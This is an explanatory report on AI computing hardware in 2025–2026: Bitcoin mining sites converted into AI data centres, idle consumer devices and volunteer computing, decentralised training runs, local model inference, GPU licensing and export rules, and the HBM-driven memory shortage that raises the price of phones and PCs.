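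The table lists some of the largest deals that mining firms and owners of former mining sites announced by the end of 2025. The capacity figures are what the companies said they would supply to the customer. Some cover only the power for computers, and others also include cooling.

| Site owner | Customer | Capacity, megawatts | Years | Value, $ billion | Value per megawatt per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
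| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | 12 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| Galaxy | CoreWeave | 526 | 15 | more than 15 | 1.9 |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | 360 | 10 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Cipher Mining | Amazon | 300 | 15 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | 245 | 15 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 | 5 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

IREN's figure is much higher because it supplies the GPUs as well as the building. Fluidstack rents computing power to AI companies, and Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's payments to TeraWulf and Hut 8.

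Mining firms can earn far more from these leases than from mining Bitcoin. At the rates of 23 November 2026, a megawatt of Antminer S21s would bring in about $610,000 a year. Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $440,000, leaving $170,000 for staff, repairs and replacing the machines. Leasing out the same megawatt brings in $1.2 million to $1.9 million a year, and the tenant usually pays for the electricity. Lease income is also fixed in dollars, while mining income falls with the price of Bitcoin.

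The conversion replaces most of the old site, though. Bitcoin machines can sit in a warehouse with large fans, and losing power for an hour costs the miner only an hour's income. AI chips need liquid cooling, fast network connections and usually backup power. TeraWulf put the cost of building for AI at $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, so a lease paying $1.9 million per megawatt a year takes about five years to cover the construction. Galaxy bought its Texas site from a struggling miner, Argo, for $65 million in December 2022, then had to spend more than a billion dollars on the first stage of the conversion.

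The shift has continued in 2026 as mining income has fallen. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, puts the total value of Hut 8's AI contracts at $26.6 billion, nearly four times that of its deal in the table. Contract values should be treated with some caution because they cover up to 15 years of payments and depend on the tenants staying in business.

The six deals in the table total about 2.2 gigawatts. No full count of AI's power use exists, but the earlier estimate of 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 allows a rough comparison. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and newer chips need less for the same computing power. If the average is 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the world's AI chips would draw 33 gigawatts with all of them running at once. The converted sites would supply about 7% of that if they were all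 complete, but some were still unfinished in mid-2026, so the actual share was smaller.

Bitcoin still uses much more power than these sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated lower and upper limits for Ethereum's power use by assuming that all miners had either the most efficient machines or the least efficient ones that were still profitable to run. The same method gives a range of 10 to 25 gigawatts for Bitcoin in November 2026, when the network ran at 1,033 exahashes per second. The most efficient machines used about 10 joules per trillion guesses, and the least efficient profitable ones used about 24, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Not all of this power could go to AI, since many sites are small, remote or outside the countries where AI companies want to build. At the same 1 kilowatt each, the AI chips that manufacturers delivered in the year to mid-2026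 need about 20 gigawatts, roughly as much as the Bitcoin network.

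## How much consumer computing power sits idle, and can AI use it?

Miners kept their graphics cards running day and night because an idle card earned nothing, but most people leave their devices unused for most of the day. Hilbert and López estimated that over the two decades to 2007 the world used only 6–9% of its general-purpose computing capacity. Scientists have borrowed some of the idle capacity since the 1990s, and several companies now want to train AI models on it.

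### How much of the capacity people use

Hilbert and López multiplied the installed capacity of each type of computer by the fraction of the day that people reported using one. Machines that run for long hours therefore account for a larger share of the computing done than of the installed capacity.

| Type of computer, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
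| PCs | 66% | 52% |
| Games consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Phones and organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |

Hilbert and López estimated that servers were in use a third of the time. Servers' share of the computing done was about 3.7 times their share of capacity, so the average machine must have been in use about 9% of the time. The same calculation gives about 7% for PCs, or 1.7 hours a day.

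These figures count an hour of typing as an hour at full speed, so they are too high, especially for phones and other devices that people use lightly for long periods.

Hilbert and López's figures for the internet show how much time in use can overstate the capacity used. People reported being online for 96 minutes a day, but the average user needed the full speed of the connection for only about nine of them. If processors were as lightly loaded as internet connections, general-purpose computers would have used only 0.6–0.8% of their capacity. Processors and connections may be loaded differently, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the 6–9% estimate could be ten times too high.

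More recent figures are guesses. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist DeLong (2026) supposed that the world's computers could do 10²² operations per second and that about 5% of this capacity was in intensive use at any moment. He placed nearly all of the total outside data centres. That is no longer true for the low-precision arithmetic he was counting, since AI chips alone could do about 6.5 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second in mid-2026.

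The growth of AI chips has probably made the world's hardware much busier on average, even if consumer devices are as idle as ever. Phones and gaming GPUs had about 4 × 10²² operations per second at the same precision as AI chips. If people use those devices 5% of the time and AI chips run 80% of the time, about half of the combined capacity is in use at any given time, on average.

### Is the idle time wasted?

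Suppose a gamer buys an RTX 5090 for $1,999 and plays for two hours a day over four years. The card costs 68 cents for each of those 2,920 hours. If the games are worth that much to the owner, the card was a sensible purchase even though it sat idle 92% of the time. A cheaper, slower card could not have made up the difference by running overnight, because a game needs each picture within a sixtieth of a second.

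Using the card's idle hours would still be cheap. It draws up to 575 watts, so an extra hour uses at most about 10 cents of electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The idle capacity is wasted only if someone else has a job worth more than the electricity, the wear on the card and the trouble of arranging the job.

Some scientists did have jobs for volunteers' computers. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, estimated that a typical volunteer project cost about $100,000 a year to run and got an average of 1 petaFLOP/s. He estimated that renting the same speed from Amazon would have cost $42 million. The comparison favors volunteer computing because it leaves out the hardware and electricity that volunteers pay for, and because it uses the price of Amazon's CPU servers. By 2018 Amazon also rented out V100 GPUs for about $3 an hour each, so 64 of them, with a combined peak speed of 1 petaFLOP/s, cost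 $1.7 million a year. Even compared with that price, volunteers saved each project a great deal of money.

### What volunteers' computers have done

In volunteer computing, people install a program that fetches small jobs from a research project, works on them when the computer is otherwise idle and sends back the results. Most projects use BOINC, free software that Anderson's team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002.

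| Project | Date | Machines taking part | Speed, petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein@Home | January 2013 | 100,000 computers a week | 1 |
| All volunteer projects in Anderson's count | 2018 | 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs | 93 |
| Folding@home | 2020 peak | 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores | 1,010 |

Einstein@Home searches telescope data for pulsars, the spinning remains of dead stars. *The Einstein@Home Search for Radio Pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 Discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project had found almost 50 by January 2013. Only 23 supercomputers had a higher peak speed than Einstein@Home at the time.

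Folding@home simulates how proteins move. When the project turned to the COVID-19 virus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) puts the network's peak speed at 1.01 exaFLOP/s, five times that of the fastest supercomputer at the time. Volunteers' devices simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, including the opening of the spike that the virus uses to enter cells.

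That speed is a deliberately low estimate, since Zimmerman and colleagues assumed every device was slower than a pre-2015 card. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) gives a higher figure of 2.43 exaFLOP/s for April 2020. Even that is only about 0.06% of AI Impacts' estimate for the world's GPUs and TPUs in early 2023.

Anderson calculated that the world's 2 billion PCs would have a combined peak speed of 6,000 exaFLOP/s if they were all current models. Volunteers in 2018 supplied 0.0016% of that. Only about one PC in 3,000 took part, and each delivered about 4% of the speed Anderson assumed for a new machine. Studies he cites suggest that 5–10% of people who learn about volunteer computing join, so most owners had probably never heard of it. Folding@home's growth shows how much participation can rise when people care about the cause.

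The tasks also had to suit the machines. Allen and colleagues list five technical conditions:

1. The computers must not need to communicate with one another.
2. Each job must involve a lot of calculation for every byte it sends or receives.
3. It should use little memory, perhaps 100 megabytes, so that the owner doesn't notice it.
4. It must save its progress often, because the owner may switch the computer off at any time.
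5. The program must run reliably on several operating systems.

Protein simulations are well suited to volunteers' computers. Folding@home splits them into independent pieces that each take from tens of minutes to a few days. A volunteer's machine contacts the server only at the start and end of each piece. BOINC can manage errors by sending the same job to two computers and comparing the answers, then checking less often once a machine has proved reliable.

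### Why training an AI model is harder

Training a language model does not meet most of these conditions. One example is Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained over the internet, partly on gaming graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026).

Memory is the first obstacle to training AI models on consumer hardware. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages used to update it. A model with about 8.6 billion parameters therefore needs about 138 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes, and the average computer in Anderson's count had 11.4 gigabytes of main memory.

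The links are also slow. If several machines each hold a copy of the model and train on different text, they normally exchange their adjustments after every step. The time to send one update is

time = parameters × bits per parameter / link speed

An update to Pluralis-8B is 138 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. Sending one update takes 38 minutes at that speed and a third of a second over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second. Training took 60,000 steps, so sending an update at every step would take more than four years from a home and less than six hours in a data centre. Epoch AI calculated that transferring the updates for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over home connections. That figure assumes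 32-bit numbers and counts both sending and receiving.

Volunteers' machines also drop out. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) studied 2.7 million computers that took part in SETI@home, a search for signals from other civilisations. A curve fitted to the data implies that half of the machines left within about ten weeks. When a machine left, SETI@home's server could send its unfinished job to another. But in conventional AI training, every machine waits for the others at each step, so losing one can stop the whole run.

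Heat and battery life further limit the use of phones. BOINC runs jobs on a phone only when the phone is plugged in and fully charged, and transfers data only over Wi-Fi. Anderson cites an estimate that mobile devices are available about 40% of the time. If each phone had a peak of 0.5 teraFLOP/s and averaged a fifth of that during those hours, about 220,000 phones would need 40 days to do the arithmetic for Pluralis-8B, even if they could exchange data instantly.

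Electricity is less of an obstacle for a small model than for a large one. An RTX 5090 uses about six times as much energy per operation as a B200 data-centre GPU in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Training Pluralis-8B entirely on RTX 5090s, at 24% of their peak speed, would take about 98,000 kilowatt-hours, or $17,000 at household prices. Hundreds of volunteers could afford to split that bill. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 16,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B. The electricity to train it on the same cards would cost about $270 million.

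### Training over the internet, 2024–2026

Researchers have worked around some of these limits, mainly by making the machines communicate less. Each machine can take many training steps alone before sharing its changes to the model. It can also send only the largest changes and round them.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) kept participants' GPUs training about 94% of the time by making updates infrequent and small. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then kept the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounded each to 2 bits. This made the update more than 146 times smaller, and exchanging updates took 70 seconds.

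This approach still requires each participant to hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues instead cut Pluralis-8B into seven stages of four to six layers and gave each machine one stage. The machines compressed their results about 100-fold before sending them to the next stage over the internet. Several machines held copies of each stage. Every 20 steps, the machines sharing a stage averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

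Averaging 5% of the parameters every 20 steps cuts the averaging traffic 400-fold. In the example above, the time needed would fall from 38 minutes per step to about 6 seconds. A step took about 58 seconds on average, so an ordinary home connection could keep up with the averaging, though it would also have to carry the results passing between stages.

The table compares four runs. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

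| Model | Year | Parameters, billion | Tokens, trillion | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | Machines of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of Pluralis's own |

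Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. But joining the training run required a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. The run shows that separate data centres can train a sizeable model over ordinary internet connections, but it provides little evidence about home computers.

Pluralis-8B comes closest to using consumer hardware. Avraham and colleagues admitted only gaming and workstation cards and one similar data-centre card, the L40S. Machines with RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards made up 55% of the 330 outside machines, but their share of the machines connected at any one time fell to about 40% by the end of the run. Half of the machines had more than 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has, so most of these cards were evidently in servers or expensive workstations. Pluralis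 also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which had 30% of the pooled speed, and put four more in each of the other stages.

The system worked well even though outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, which implies an average stay of about three days. For each unit of peak speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable H100 cluster. The model's prediction error was only slightly higher than in a reference run on a dedicated cluster, but the reference run used the same compression, so the comparison does not show how much the compression itself raised the error.

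All four runs were tiny compared with those of the largest AI companies. Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, released in 2025. Frontier training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, fast enough to catch up in five or six years. The two runs from 2026 do not continue that trend, since neither exceeds 6 × 10²³ operations, the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest decentralised runs at the end of 2025.

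Epoch AI's article concludes that training frontier models over the internet is probably feasible, but that supporters of the approach are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade. For comparison, it estimates that Folding@home volunteers' machines in 2020, running at 2.43 exaFLOP/s for 100 days, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as training GPT-4 took. This is an upper limit, because it assumes perfect efficiency and includes many machines with too little memory to take part. At the 24% of peak speed that Pluralis-8B's machines achieved, the figure would be about 5 × 10²⁴.

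Splitting training across groups of machines also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect on the model as losing a third of the computation. If that pattern continued up to 10,000 groups, training would take six times as much computation as in a single data centre.

Some parts of AI development suit scattered machines better. To train a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems, then score the attempts and adjust the model to favour the better ones. The attempts are independent, like Folding@home's work units. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, using more than 800 machines in different places. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the model. But each copy of the model takes 64 gigabytes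 at 16 bits per parameter, too much for a single gaming card.

Phones could also train a model on their owners' data and share only the resulting changes to the model, a method called federated learning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) surveys ways to apply it to language models. In the usual version, each device trains its own copy of the model, so memory limits still apply.

The largest AI companies have little reason to use home computers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could split a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen huge data centres thousands of kilometres apart. Their owner could pay for dedicated fibre between them.

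### Running open models at home

Owners can make better use of their own hardware by running models that someone else has trained. This needs no link to other machines, but the model must fit in memory. For a single user, the device reads all the parameters once per token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model in bytes

The table applies this limit to models stored at 4 bits per parameter. The phone is assumed to be a high-end device with 12 gigabytes of memory.

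| Device | Bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60 | 40 | 15 | does not fit |
| Mac Studio, 36 gigabytes | 410 | 270 | 100 | 26 |
| RTX 5090, 32 gigabytes | 1,792 | 1,200 | 450 | 110 |

Real speeds are lower, especially on a hot phone. But someone reading 250 words a minute takes in only about six tokens per second, so even a phone can generate text faster than its owner reads. Model size is a harder limit. DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which would require the memory of 11 RTX 5090s. Smaller models are less capable, so people who need the best results still send their requests to a data centre.

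Long jobs that can run unattended are a good use for idle hours. DeLong used a Mac Studio with 36 gigabytes of memory to translate a scanned French book into English, which took five hours. He did not yet know how accurate the translation was.

### Restrictions on gaming cards

NVIDIA's licensing rules suggest that gaming cards are useful for AI. Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce and Titan cards to forbid "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). It has kept this wording in its GeForce licence.

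NVIDIA said it had not designed GeForce cards for data centres, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Many customers thought it wanted them to buy its more expensive cards. The licence's exception for cryptocurrency mining weakens NVIDIA's explanation, since mining puts a card under a heavy load all day. Prices also support the customers' view, since in 2017 the GTX 1080 Ti was slightly faster in 32-bit arithmetic than the P100 data-centre GPU, at about an eighth of the price. But the P100 had faster memory and better links to other GPUs, which matter for large models.

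Some firms have rented out gaming cards despite the licence. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a person starting a cloud company named two firms that rented out GeForce cards for machine learning. Someone replied that NVIDIA did not allow this in a data centre.

The US government has also restricted the fastest gaming cards. Under its October 2023 export rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Companies need permission to sell chips that score 4,800 or more to China, but slower gaming cards are mostly exempt. The RTX 4090 can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 5,280, compared with about 15,800 for an H100.

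NVIDIA responded by selling the RTX 4090 D in China, with 11% fewer processors than the RTX 4090. The next generation's RTX 5090 D had as many processors and as much memory as the ordinary RTX 5090, but NVIDIA reduced its speed in AI arithmetic by 29%. Games ran about as fast on both versions of the 5090.

The score measures only arithmetic, so a card that exceeds the limit is not necessarily good for training large models. Memory matters at least as much, and in 2025 the US government began to restrict memory bandwidth too. That August, NVIDIA released a new version of the RTX 5090 D with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less bandwidth. By the formula above, the lower bandwidth makes the card a quarter slower at running a language model for one user.

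## Does AI now take chips and memory from consumer devices?

Most AI hardware is newly made, and its makers need some of the same factories that supply phones, PCs and games consoles. Since late 2025, AI has taken a good deal of the memory that would otherwise have gone into those devices. It competes with them less for processors and hardly at all for chip packaging.

### What the devices share

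An AI chip needs large processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins them. A phone or PC needs a processor, ordinary memory and flash storage.

Among processors, AI and consumer production overlap most closely at NVIDIA. Its B200 AI chip and RTX 5090 gaming card both use TSMC's 5-nanometre family and dies of about 8 square centimetres. TSMC can switch a production line between them by using different masks on the next batch of wafers, and the finished chips are ready some months later. Moving a chip to a different process takes much longer because engineers have to redesign it.

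NVIDIA has a strong reason to prioritize AI chips over gaming cards. A wafer holds about 65 dies of this size. If 45 are usable, they are enough for 22 B200s, which use two dies each, or 45 RTX 5090s, which use one. The wafer would bring in $770,000 as B200s, at an assumed $35,000 each, or $90,000 as RTX 5090s at list price. The B200 also needs more expensive memory and packaging, but the extra cost is much smaller than the difference in revenue. However, NVIDIA can make more B200s only if it can get the HBM and packaging for them. While either is in short supply, wafers that can't be used for AI chips can go to gaming cards.

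Memory makers face a similar choice. 卜 reports in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* that Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, said HBM competes for the same wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs. The maker must choose between them when it starts a wafer, because an HBM die needs room for vertical connections. It then thins, stacks and tests the HBM dies on special equipment. A company that already has this equipment can change its mix of HBM and ordinary DRAM within months.

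HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, according to 卜. A forecast by the market researcher TrendForce implies nearly the same ratio. By the end of 2027, as 金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026) reports, HBM will take about 30% of the main makers' DRAM wafers but provide only 13% of DRAM supply in bits:

(30 / 13) / (70 / 87) = 2.9

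Each gigabyte of HBM therefore costs phones and PCs nearly three gigabytes of ordinary memory, as long as the factories are full.

HBM has also begun to use factory capacity that could make processors, because the bottom layer of the newest stacks is a logic chip. According to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026), these layers took up 50–60% of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity in August 2026. The effect on the whole industry is smaller, because TSMC makes far more leading-edge chips than Samsung.

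Packaging is different because phones and PCs hardly use TSMC's CoWoS method. A new CoWoS line therefore takes no capacity directly from them, but it may do so indirectly by letting NVIDIA turn more wafers into AI chips.

New memory factories take years to open. Samsung planned to start building an HBM plant at Onyang in South Korea in October 2026 and to begin production there in 2029, according to *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026). So when AI companies suddenly want more memory, makers can meet the demand quickly only by supplying less to other customers.

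### How much of the output goes to AI

Two rough methods give AI's share of leading-edge wafers, meaning those from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre families.

The first method counts chips. Manufacturers delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If each used one large die and each wafer yielded 45 usable dies, the chips needed about 440,000 wafers. The two process families brought in 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, or roughly $63 billion. At an average of $18,000 per wafer, that is 3.5 million wafers, of which AI chips took 13%. The share would be 10% with 58 usable dies per wafer and 20% with 29. These estimates leave out the CPUs and networking chips that AI servers also need.

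The second method estimates AI's share of wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. If all of that revenue had come from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, AI would have used about a third of them, but some of it came from packaging. The true share was therefore probably between a tenth and a third, and it has likely risen since.

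Phone makers do not seem to have lost many leading-edge wafers so far. TSMC earned more from phone chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in an average quarter of 2025, although phone shipments fell sharply. Higher prices and Apple's autumn launch explain some of the increase.

In memory, AI's share depends on what one counts. Kim put HBM at about 20% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2026 and nearly 30% in 2027. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, ordinary DRAM's share would fall from 80% to 70%, a loss of one-eighth. (卜 suggests that the squeeze could be two to three times the change in share, but this counts HBM's extra area twice, because the percentages already measure wafers.)

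AI servers also use ordinary memory. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules together make up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026 (reported by 龙 in *AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%*). That figure includes memory for servers that do no AI work.

IDC reaches a similar number by counting contracts. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available DRAM and flash storage capacity. Not all of this half goes to AI either. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, notes that Samsung's long-term agreements increasingly cover makers of phones, cars and network equipment.

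### The memory shortage

When memory factories are full, the competition for wafers in any one month is nearly the zero-sum game that IDC (2025) described, but total output still grows over time. IDC expected DRAM supply to rise 16% in 2026 and flash storage supply to rise 17%, both less than usual. Demand grew much faster, and prices rose steeply.

The table combines TrendForce's contract prices, IDC's estimate for phone makers, and a survey of shop prices from Burke, Williams and Thang's *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (2026).

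| Product | Period | Price at the end, as a multiple of the starting price |
|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM, contract | Mid-2025 to end of 2026 (forecast) | 6.1 |
| Server flash drives, contract | Mid-2025 to end of 2026 (forecast) | 4.5 |
| Memory for smartphones | Year to autumn 2026 | 4.5 |
| 32 gigabytes of DDR5 memory for a PC, retail | Year to September 2026 | 4.6 |
| 2-terabyte NVMe drive for a PC, retail | Year to September 2026 | 2.4 |

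Phones and gaming PCs contain no HBM, yet the price of their memory has risen almost as much as that of server memory. We would expect this if HBM, server memory and consumer memory all come from the same supply of wafers.

AI companies are paying more as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total capital spending should rise 50% in 2027, so their memory bill would more than double (1.5 × 68 / 47 = 2.2). TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow only 27% that year, so most of the increase would come from higher prices per gigabyte. The report lists ways for cloud companies to economise, including putting less HBM on future AI chips.

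Manufacturers expect the shortage to last. In October 2026 Samsung said it had sold all of its HBM for 2027 and was still getting requests for more. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 72%. Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028, partly because the next generations of HBM have larger dies and need more wiring steps. Its American rival Micron has signed long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion and would not say when the shortage will end (Shilov, 2026, *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion*).

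### Fewer and more expensive phones and PCs

IDC published its latest forecast on 2 December 2026. The table's phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and its PC figure for 2025 were calculated from the growth rates that Gangwar reports.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped, millions | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped, millions | 296 | 255 | 227 |

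Smartphone shipments would fall by a quarter in two years and drop below a billion for the first time since 2012. Buyers would still spend about $650 billion on phones in 2027, slightly more than in 2026. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) adds that IDC expects a recovery of only 3.1% in 2028.

Phones costing less than $200 account for the whole forecast decline. IDC expects their shipments to fall by about 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That is more than the fall in total shipments, so shipments of phones costing $200 or more would grow from about 737 million to 773 million. Some of those would be models that cost less than $200 before their prices rose.

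Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their price. Suppose a $150 phone contained $20 of memory in 2025 and a $1,000 phone contained $50. At 4.5 times the 2025 price, the memory would cost $70 more in the first phone and $175 more in the second. To pass this on, the manufacturer would have to raise the price of the cheap phone by 47%, but that of the expensive one by only 18%. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) report in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter. They forecast a fall of 24.3% for all Android phones over the year but only 1.3% for iPhones.

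These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall 12.9% in 2026 and then grow 1.9% in 2027. By August it expected a 16.7% fall in 2026, and by December it expected falls of 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027. The research firm Counterpoint is less pessimistic. It expects about 81 phones to ship in 2027 and 86 in 2028 for every 100 shipped in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's figures work out at 75 and 77.

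Phone and PC shipments are already falling. Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). PC shipments fell 20.1%, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Counterpoint found a similar 21% fall in PC shipments and expected a 27% fall in the fourth quarter (Kang, *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

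### Graphics cards and consoles

Gaming cards use GDDR memory, a type of DRAM, so the shortage affects them too. Peddie's count of PC graphics chips fell only 1.3% in the last quarter of 2025, but in February 2026 NVIDIA warned investors that limited supply would hold back gaming sales in the coming quarter and beyond. The Information reported the same month that NVIDIA had postponed a new line of gaming cards because of the memory shortage.

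NVIDIA's gaming revenue has probably not fallen, however. Even if gaming made up only half of Edge Computing revenue in the quarter to October 2026, it would have brought in $4.1 billion, about the same as in an average quarter of fiscal 2026. Gamers may still be getting fewer cards, because higher prices can keep revenue steady while the number of cards sold falls.

Building a gaming PC has become much more expensive. Burke and colleagues found that the price of 64 gigabytes of fast memory had risen from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. That increase is more than half the list price of an RTX 5090 graphics card.

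Consoles used to get cheaper as their parts did, but in 2025 their prices rose. In the US, Microsoft raised the price of the Xbox Series X from $500 to $600 in May and $650 in October, and Sony raised the price of the standard PlayStation 5 from $500 to $550 in August. AI was probably not the main cause, because IDC dates the memory shortage to late 2025. New US tariffs on imports are a better explanation. But the shortage has since made the PlayStation 5, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, more expensive to build.

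### Other reasons for the decline

A saturated market explains why smartphone sales stopped growing a decade ago, but not why they suddenly fell by one-fourth or why Android phones did so much worse than iPhones. The fall in PC shipments is even harder to explain this way. Shipments had grown for nine quarters in a row before they fell in the second quarter of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *PC shipments fall in Q2 after two-year growth*. Some of that growth came from sales that would otherwise have happened later, because many owners replaced their computers when Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

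People are also keeping their phones for longer, but IDC attributes this largely to higher prices. It is therefore as much an effect of the shortage as a cause of the decline.

Tariffs cannot explain much of the fall in phone sales. They raise prices mainly in the United States, while IDC expected shipments in emerging markets to fall by more than 20% in 2026.

The timing of orders matters more for PCs. Shops and manufacturers stocked up early in 2026 to avoid higher prices, then ordered less. Adding the second and third quarters together removes part of this effect. IDC's figures imply that about 132 million PCs shipped in those six months, 12% fewer than the 150 million a year earlier. So early buying exaggerated the third-quarter fall, but shipments were falling anyway. IDC also blames a weakening economy for the decline.

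The shortage has causes besides AI. Demand for phones and PCs dropped after the pandemic, leaving memory makers with a severe glut in 2022 and 2023. They cut production and investment, so they had less spare capacity when AI orders surged.

### A memory cycle or a lasting change

Memory has always gone through booms and slumps. High prices lead every maker to build factories, and prices collapse when the factories open at about the same time. A 72% margin is a strong reason to build, and IDC expects smaller Chinese suppliers to provide some relief.

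Memory prices are already rising more slowly. IDC reports that memory costs for phone makers rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 50–100% in each of the preceding quarters. TrendForce expects increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink through 2027, to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounding the four quarterly forecasts still gives an increase of 8–31% over the year.

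There are also signs of the over-ordering that came before earlier gluts. IDC says PC sellers worry about holding too much stock, and some phone makers have raised production because they expect parts to be scarcer next year. If buyers order more than they need, memory makers may mistake the extra orders for lasting demand.

Burke and colleagues argue that long-term contracts may have ended the cycle, to the detriment of consumers. Han (2026) reports in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* that such contracts cover 50–70% of capacity at the main memory makers and now run for up to five years instead of three. They make a brief fall in AI demand less likely to lower prices. They also leave other buyers more exposed to shortages. If contracts cover 60 of every 100 gigabytes and a factory problem cuts output to 95, buyers without contracts get 35 gigabytes instead of 40. Their supply falls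 by 12.5%, while total output falls by 5%.

But a contract only settles who gets the memory. It doesn't reduce how much factories can make, and it may even encourage makers to build more capacity because it guarantees sales. It also can't keep demand high after it expires.

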